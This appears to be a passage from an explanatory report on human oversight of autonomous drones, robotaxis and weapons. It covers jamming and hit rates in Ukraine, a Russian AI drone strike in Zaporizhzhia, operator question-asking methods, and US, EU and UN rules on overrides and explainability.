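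Choosing a controller that people can inspect might also reduce performance, if nobody can explain the best available controller. There is little direct evidence on this for drones. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which learned models propose actions, written rules can veto them, and a validated physics calculation determines the final decision. The approach scored highest of five methods, including language models trained for the task, at predicting the risk of collisions in orbit. In a separate application to airflow simulation, the paper attributes 13 percentage points of one quality measure to the rules.

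The company that built GURU wrote the paper. Orbits also suit this approach unusually well because physicists can calculate them accurately, while a drone has no comparable calculation for distinguishing mist from glare on water. The result shows that a checkable design doesn't always lose accuracy, but a checkable vision system over a river could still be less accurate.

### Jamming and hit rates in Ukraine

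In war, the biggest drawback of an override is that it depends on a link the enemy can jam. Enemy jamming brought down the aircraft in 31% of the sorties flown by Jajcay's team. By his count, 43% of sorties hit their intended target, or between 20% and 30% if he included requests the team had to decline beforehand because of weather, faults or interference.

Terminal guidance is meant to solve this problem. A pilot selects the target while the link still works, and software steers the drone through the last part of the flight. The best-known figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The report draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officers.

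| Source | How the drone reaches its target | Reported hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jajcay | Pilot steers by radio | 43% of sorties flown |
| CSIS | Pilot steers by radio | About 10–20% |
| CSIS | Autonomous navigation | About 70–80% |
| Euromaidan Press | Software locks on to the target | 80%, according to developers |
| Euromaidan Press | Skilled pilot with good equipment | About 80%, according to a unit commander |

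These numbers come from an uncontrolled comparison in which the pilots, targets, weather and jamming all differed, and developers have an interest in reporting a high figure. CSIS notes that the autonomous drones' precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The commander quoted by Euromaidan Press had tested lock-on a couple of times and found the results inconclusive, because the target had to stand out clearly from its background.

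Jajcay's count allows a rough check on where the improvement comes from. Jamming by either side and interference from other drones together ended about 37% of his team's sorties. If those drones had kept their links and hit their targets as often as the rest, the hit rate would have been 43/63, or 68%, which is close to the lower end of the CSIS range for autonomous navigation. Most of the gain may therefore come from no longer needing a radio link near the target, and little of it from software that aims better than a good pilot.

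CSIS reports that a force can often achieve its objective with one or two autonomous drones instead of eight or nine. At Jajcay's figure of about $500 per sortie, that would reduce the cost per target from more than $4,000 to $1,000 or less, before adding the price of the guidance module. Trench Art, a newsletter on military technology, reports that AI targeting spread widely among FPV drones in 2025 and reached larger fixed-wing drones in 2026. It considers the jamming problem Jajcay described to be largely solved.

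A pilot who has selected the target has still made the most important decision, but loses the chance to change it. CSIS says that target recognition has improved from about 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. At an assumed speed of 25 metres per second, a drone flies for 12 seconds after locking on at 300 metres, and for 80 seconds after locking on at 2 kilometres. If jamming cuts the link during those 80 seconds and a family walks up to the target vehicle, nobody can call off the attack.

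A designer could make the drone abandon its attack whenever the link fails. This would preserve the override, but the enemy could then stop the drone by jamming the link. Based on figures from Jajcay's team, the attacker would lose almost a third of its sorties.

Fibre-optic drones avoid this choice. They carry video and the pilot's commands over a thin cable that unwinds behind them, so radio jamming has no effect and the pilot can abort until the last moment. Jajcay, who hadn't flown them himself, says that one with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a similar radio drone. The cable can snag, the drone can't easily circle or double back, and supplies were short. At that price, a fibre-optic drone is cheaper per hit only if it hits more than twice as often. If it reached 68%, the radio drone's rate would have to be below 34%, which is plausible where jamming is heavy. Where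 the radio drone does better than that, the fibre-optic drone costs more per hit, and the extra money pays for the ability to stop an attack.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), in the New York Times, reported the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team. They said that people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and that near the end it chose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks. The drone did not reach its target and, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled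 drone* (2026), failed to get around a nearby building.

Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) explains that the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting radio signals. This was the investigators' main evidence that the drones were autonomous. The drone's computer was a small Nvidia model that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said its contents were unencrypted and included images of the terrain for navigation and code showing what kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise.

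This evidence comes from one side in the war and from the wreckage of several drones. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article. Reporters did see two of the other drones and photographed their computers, which Nvidia confirmed were its product. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes another type of Russian drone, the V2U, and says intercepted ones also lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia attack would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

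If the drone had carried a working link, an operator might have seen the wall or the people near it and turned the drone away, but might also have hit the wall. Jajcay says even experienced pilots routinely crash into trees and power lines, and that radio contact often fails close to the ground.

It is also unclear whether this operator would have wanted to stop. An override lets an operator prevent a mistake, but it gives no protection against an operator who intends the harm. Local air-defence officials said that Russia had been aiming its test drones at civilian objects such as petrol pumps and propane tanks, as well as at recruitment centres. The Institute for the Study of War, another Washington research group, observes that FPV pilots can see what they are about to hit, yet Russian pilots hit clearly civilian targets so often that people call the practice a "human safari".

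### What it costs to have no control

Without an override, nobody can stop a machine from acting on an error. The people at the petrol station died, and their deaths can't be measured in the same units as a saving per target. The comparison is easier in civil use. If an operator costs $60 an hour and explanations reduce the number of drones per operator from seven to five, supervision costs $12 per drone-hour instead of $8.57. At $10,000 per accident, the explanations pay for themselves if they prevent one accident in about every 2,900 drone-hours. They might not prevent that many for a company that flies over empty fields, but over streets, preventing a single injury could save enough to cover the added expense.

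A company can also lose its permission to operate. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then started to pull over, dragging the pedestrian underneath it for about 20 feet. Pulling over is a standard way to reach a safe state, but here it made the injuries worse. A person looking at the scene would have had good reason to leave the car where it was. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, citing safety and the company's misrepresentation of safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

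But adding a person doesn't remove this risk. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies had all said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's blackout, caused partly by too many requests to people, also led to hearings before the city and the state regulator.

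### Ways to cut the price

Supervision by exception is the cheapest arrangement in common use. The vehicle runs alone and calls a person only when it has a problem, which is how one Waymo agent can cover 43 cars. But the operator starts each case without having watched what led up to it, and isn't alerted to problems the vehicle hasn't detected. The arrangement also fails when requests for help become common, as they did in the blackout. A company can plan for that by keeping reserve staff or by limiting how many vehicles may run when requests rise. Either measure adds expense or reduces the number of rides on ordinary days.

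Limits approved in advance need no link during the flight. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports a test in which a Swedish drone chose and bombed a target by itself but relied on a map that a person had drawn. Such a map can't show who has entered the area since. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) makes the same point about jammed weapons, which humans can control only through decisions made before launch. The people who programmed the Zaporizhzhia drone chose a place and a category of target, and neither choice included the three victims.

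A more promising method for civil drones is to ask the operator one precise question instead of handing over control. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Knowledge-Gap in Drone Planning via LLM-based Active Elicitation* that a drone in difficulty often can fly well enough but lacks a fact, which the operator may know even if they fly badly. If the drone meets smoke, their software plans one route assuming the smoke is safe to fly through and another assuming it isn't. The drone carries on without asking if the routes are nearly the same; otherwise, a language model writes a yes/no question for the operator, such as whether the smoke is safe.

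The software prefers the question that should remove the most uncertainty:

gain = H(before) − average H(after the answer)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose the drone must fetch medicine from one of four equally likely boxes, so that H is 2 bits. Two of the boxes are red. Asking whether the right box is red leaves two candidates whatever the answer, for a gain of 1 bit. This is better than asking whether it is the box on the far left, which identifies the box a quarter of the time but otherwise leaves three candidates, for an average gain of 0.81 bits.

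Fang and colleagues tested this in a simulated warehouse fire with two unknowns: a patch of smoke and a closed room that might hold a second victim.

| Method | Missions completed | Questions per mission |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 77% | 0 |
| Always ask | 100% | 2.0 |
| Ask only if the answer matters | 100% | 1.4 |

Fang and colleagues also flew a real drone in 20 trials with different arrangements of boxes. It succeeded every time when it could ask the operator questions, compared with 35% for a version that couldn't. These are good results for such short questions, but they mostly show that asking is better than guessing. The method is presented as an alternative to takeovers but was never compared with one. The software also treats the operator's answer as true and discards every plan that conflicts with it, so if the operator wrongly says the smoke is safe, the drone flies into it.

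Short questions may raise fan-out less than expected, because an operator who has been looking at another drone must first work out where the one asking is and what it can see. If an interaction took 5 seconds instead of 20, the formula would allow 25 drones per operator instead of seven. If getting oriented adds ten seconds, the number falls to nine. The drone could shorten that delay by sending the relevant image with its question.

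Waymo's confirmation checks caused a queue even though the questions were already fairly precise, because each car sent its own request about the same event. Waymo's remedy is to give the whole fleet information about power cuts. One report of a power cut in a district could replace hundreds of confirmations, but if that report were wrong, every car in the district would have the wrong information at once.

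## What law and military policy require

Some rules require that a person be able to understand an autonomous system or stop it, so armies and companies can't always choose the cheapest form of supervision. Rules about stopping are more common and usually more specific than rules about explanation.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Explanation | Override | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | US military | Interface that trained operators can readily understand | Ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways | In force since January 2023 |
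| US Senate committee's draft | US military | Records of the data and logic behind target selection | Means of intervention or termination | Not law as of 8 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Mainly providers of high-risk civil AI | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Stop button or similar procedure | Adopted in 2024; start date depends on the type of system |
| US drone rule, Part 107 | Pilots of small civil drones | None | Pilot can direct the drone | In force |
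| EU drone regulation 2019/947 | Civil drone operators and pilots | None | Pilot can intervene, except in authorised autonomous flights | In force |
| UN experts' text on autonomous weapons | Nobody | "Explainable" in some drafts but not in the final text | Deactivation or self-destruction in the December 2025 draft | Adopted in September 2026 without legal force |

### The US military's rules

Directive 3000.09 is the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government white paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The department also distinguishes judgment from manual control. Judgment covers the broader decisions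 about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and a commander can make them all before launch.

The directive therefore allows weapons that choose their own targets, but three senior officials must approve such a weapon before development and again before the military fields it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for an urgent military need. Some weapons that an operator supervises are exempt, including ones that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were similar to these exempt weapons.

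The rule on stopping comes from the department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020. The "governable" principle, which the directive repeats, calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", but doesn't specify that a person must do this. The advisory board's draft referred to "human or automated" disengagement, and a drone that detected its own fault and shut down would arguably satisfy the final wording too.

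The principle also covers only unintended behaviour. Suppose a drone is flying towards the right vehicle when a family walks up to the vehicle. The drone is behaving as intended, but the operator has a very good reason to stop it. Another part of the directive helps in some such cases, because it says a weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. But if the family is inside the permitted area, the drone is still within those limits.

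The "traceable" principle is the closest the department comes to requiring explanations. It requires that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and that its methods, data sources and documentation be open to audit. An engineer could use those records to look up which images trained the search drone's mist detector, but they wouldn't tell the operator why the drone had just descended. The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A screen that clearly showed "descending" could meet that requirement without giving a reason.

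The January 2023 version was still current in mid-2026. That July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more precise. Its draft of the annual defence bill would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons and intervene or stop them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The weapons would also need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, monitoring data for their controllers, and records of "target selection data and logic".

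These provisions come closer than the directive to requiring both an explanation and an override. The records could resemble the saved transitions that a search drone's software uses to build its explanations, but investigators might be the only people who see them. It is also unclear what counts as the "logic" of a neural network that contains no readable rules.

The requirement for a means of intervention also leaves open whether that means must work under jamming. If it must, the rule would exclude most radio-controlled drones that keep attacking after losing their link. If the means only has to work when the radio does, the rule would exclude few drones except those built without a receiver.

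The committee's draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, but it would ban their use for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could help show how often operators catch real errors, something laboratory experiments measure poorly. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the weapons work against realistic opponents, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

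The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December, when Congress was still working on the bill. The committee's provisions were therefore not binding at that point, and the 2023 directive still applied.

### The EU's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include AI for certain uses in policing, recruitment and critical infrastructure. The overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

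The Act doesn't define a safe state or set a time limit for reaching it. Article 14 also requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that a particular system needs less. That flexibility is reasonable because the law covers both recruitment software, which is harmless to halt, and industrial machinery, which may not be safe to halt halfway through a movement. But it leaves the hardest design decision to the provider and to later technical standards.

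The overseer must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available, and must remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since people can know about the bias and still accept a wrong answer. Article 86 of the Act separately gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. Someone who was refused a loan could use this right, but an operator who wants to know what a machine is about to do could not.

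The stop button suits a human on the loop, but for one use the Act goes further and requires humans in the loop. If a system identifies somebody remotely from biometric data such as a face, two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

Under the original Act, Article 14 would apply to systems in listed areas such as policing from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Negotiators for the Parliament and member states provisionally agreed in May 2026 to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

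Even then, Article 14 won't apply directly to the flight software of most drones or the driving software of robotaxis. The Act leaves aircraft and motor vehicles to their own safety laws, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. A drone can still carry a system that Article 14 covers, such as police software that identifies faces in a crowd.

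The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same search software to an army and a fire brigade, the exclusion covers only the army's use. The Act therefore doesn't cover the weapons for which a failed override can be deadliest, although it is the law that most clearly requires an override.

### Civil drones beyond the pilot's sight

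The Federal Aviation Administration's Part 107 requires the pilot of a small commercial drone in the United States to be able to direct the aircraft so that it complies with the regulations. The pilot or an observer must also keep the drone in sight unless the agency grants a waiver. The rule doesn't require the drone to explain its actions, though explanations matter less when somebody can see it.

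The FAA's proposed Part 108 would make it routine to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. It relies on highly automated drones with simplified controls. Instead of a conventional pilot, a company would have flight coordinators to oversee its drones and an operations supervisor responsible for the whole operation. A coordinator would still be able to halt a flight, perhaps by sending the drone home or ordering it to land, but might have no control sticks for taking over and steering it around a cable.

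The proposal would also change who has to avoid a collision. In some areas, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The FAA reopened public comments on this in January 2026, and congressional auditors later found gaps in its planning for collision avoidance. If the pilot of a small plane doesn't see a drone in time and the drone's coordinator doesn't know the plane is there, neither can prevent a collision, however well their controls work.

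Part 108 isn't in force. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, and the final rule has been under White House review since July 2026. Ryan's *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that the agency missed Congress's 7 December deadline.

EU Regulation 2019/947 defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot can't intervene. A drone that follows a route by itself is considered automatic, not autonomous, if a pilot can take over. The DroneResponse drones, which classify the weather and choose their own altitude, therefore might not count as autonomous under the regulation.

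The regulation doesn't allow autonomous operations in its "open" category, which covers low-risk flights within the pilot's sight. The pilot must be able to keep control except when the link fails. Flights beyond the pilot's sight generally belong to the "specific" category, in which an operator normally needs authorisation based on a risk assessment. Regulators can permit autonomous operations there if the operator shows that other measures make the flights safe enough.

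A standard European scenario lets operators make some flights beyond the pilot's sight over thinly populated areas without an individual authorisation. It requires a way to end the flight that is independent of the automatic flight control system and forces the drone down. This requirement addresses the problem in the coastal simulation, where a drone hit a building because its stop command had to pass through the faulty program.

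Neither US nor European rules require a civil drone to explain its actions. This may be because overrides are much easier to certify than explanations. An inspector can press the override button 100 times and measure how long the drone takes to descend. To check an explanation, the inspector would have to establish what caused the drone's action, and no regulator has a standard test for that.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

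Explainability came closest to becoming an international standard for weapons during talks in Geneva. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) meets there to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. From 2024, the group's Dutch chair developed the "rolling text", a draft of elements for a possible agreement.

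The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) dropped a clause calling on states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". In January 2026, Human Rights Watch asked the group to restore it, arguing that these qualities are essential to meaningful human control. Some other participants also wanted the language on predictability, traceability and reliability restored, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

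The December text still called for "understandable human-machine interfaces", but an understandable interface doesn't make a weapon explainable. A screen might clearly show that a weapon has selected a truck and will hit it in 40 seconds, even if nobody knows why the software classified the truck as military. The deleted clause was also vague, because an "explainable" effect could be one that a commander can account for before launch, an operator can ask about during the attack, or an investigator can reconstruct afterwards.

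The clause returned in the July 2026 draft, in a form that covered how the weapon operates and functions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) welcomed this, and its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) linked the requirement to the ban on indiscriminate attacks, since people cannot direct a weapon at a lawful target unless they can anticipate what it will do.

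On 3 September, the chair acknowledged that some delegations didn't accept that the paragraph's terms had an agreed meaning in international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript of the session, the chair sought a compromise by adding a clarification of the terms and by changing a requirement to ensure understanding into one to ensure that something "can be understood". Providing a manual might satisfy the new wording, even if nobody reads it.

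The experts adopted their report by consensus the next day without the disputed terms. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the final text affirms the need for human control and judgment but omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organisation blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening provisions that had wide support. The US delegation had said the text must state existing legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything else. "Explainable" is open to that objection because the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require explainability.

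The drafts were more consistent about the ability to stop a weapon. The December text called on states to ensure that weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) listed the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon among the parts of the draft worth keeping.

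Because of the "and/or", the December wording doesn't guarantee anyone an override. A drone with no radio would comply if a timer destroyed it after 20 minutes, even though nobody could stop it before then. The timer usefully limits how long an error can last, but it can't respond to a particular error.

The same text relied heavily on limits set before launch. It called on states to restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon could carry out by itself, and to prevent it from significantly changing its mission without a person's involvement. The experts' 2023 report had already called for limits on targets, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

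Just before the final adoption, the chair clarified that whether the definition covers a weapon depends on what the weapon can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. A United Nations transcript also records a distinction between a specific group of targets and a category. Officers who identify a particular formation of tanks and send a weapon against it have determined the targets themselves. If they instead tell the weapon to attack any tank it finds, the weapon determines which one, so choosing the category doesn't take the weapon outside the definition.

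Türkiye then stated for the record that it would accept the text only on the understanding that this created no new obligations, and that "control" and "human judgment" didn't require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Other states could join the same consensus while hoping for a treaty that required much more.

### The Review Conference

Support for turning the rolling text into a treaty had grown by then. In September 2025, 42 states called it a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 backed work on this basis, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

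At their November 2026 Review Conference in Geneva, the treaty's members did not authorise negotiations on a binding agreement, because the CCW works by consensus and the United States, Russia and other military powers objected. Instead, the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, according to JURIST, a legal news service. States will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

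The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called this a significant step forward because the experts now have a mandate to draft an instrument rather than just its elements. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The talks are continuing, but for at least two more years the CCW will have no rule specifically requiring that a person be able to stop an autonomous weapon.

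The United States prefers voluntary norms. Its 2023 political declaration on military AI includes safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Most participating governments replied that the existing laws of war weren't written for automated targeting decisions. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

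### Control before launch or during flight

The two sides disagree more about a treaty than about whether a person must watch every weapon until impact. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A commander could still send an autonomous weapon against a tank, subject to limits on place and time.

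Artillery is a good precedent for the view that control before launch can be enough. A gun crew can't recall a shell, and the law judges commanders by what they knew or should have known when the crew fired. But a shell lands within a minute or two, near where the crew aimed it, while an autonomous weapon may search for hours and select an object that nobody had seen at launch.

Limits on area and time make the two cases more alike. In an invented example, vehicles that a weapon could mistake for its target enter each square kilometre at an average rate of 0.1 per hour, independently of one another. If the weapon searches an area of A square kilometres for t hours, the chance that at least one such vehicle enters is

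1 − e^(−0.1 × A × t)

| Area searched | Duration | Chance that a similar vehicle enters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km² | 10 minutes | 3% |
| 10 km² | 1 hour | 63% |
| 50 km² | 6 hours | Almost 100% |

A commander who has just checked the smallest area can reasonably take responsibility for what the weapon finds there. In the largest area, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the software can tell the vehicles apart. The calculation understates the risk where a predictable event is about to happen, such as the end of a school day, and overstates it for an empty stretch of sea.

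Limits of this kind work less well when the target's legal status can change quickly. A tank will usually still be a military target ten minutes later, but a soldier can surrender or be wounded seconds before impact. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It gives a similar warning about objects that are military targets only because of their current use. For example, a civilian bus may carry troops in the morning and return to its normal route before the weapon reaches it.

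An operator could call off the attack on the bus only if the link survived jamming and the operator noticed the passengers and recognised the mistake in time. Requiring control during flight is therefore easiest to justify when the target's status may change and the link is likely to keep working, and hardest to apply to a missile flying through heavy jamming towards a warship.

Much of this disagreement is about how often the scene changes between launch and impact, how well software recognises surrender, and how many errors an operator with a live link would catch. Tests could help settle these questions. Armies are best placed to collect the data, but they have reasons to keep it secret. Better data alone won't settle whether existing law forbids the dangerous uses, because that is a question of legal interpretation.

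The disagreement over autonomous weapons is partly about values, which better data can't settle. If an autonomous weapon attacked the wrong person half as often as soldiers do, someone who cared only about the number of victims would choose the weapon. Human Rights Watch would still object, because it also argues that machines that target people violate human dignity. Governments that want these weapons may give more weight to protecting their own soldiers and population, which is also a moral consideration, but they would still have to show that the weapons provide the protection they expect.

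The case for a binding treaty rests partly on a prediction that it would change what states do. States have avoided the CCW's consensus rule before by negotiating treaties outside the CCW, including the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Most of the world's countries joined the mine ban. The United States and Russia joined neither, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the mine ban because of the threat from Russia.
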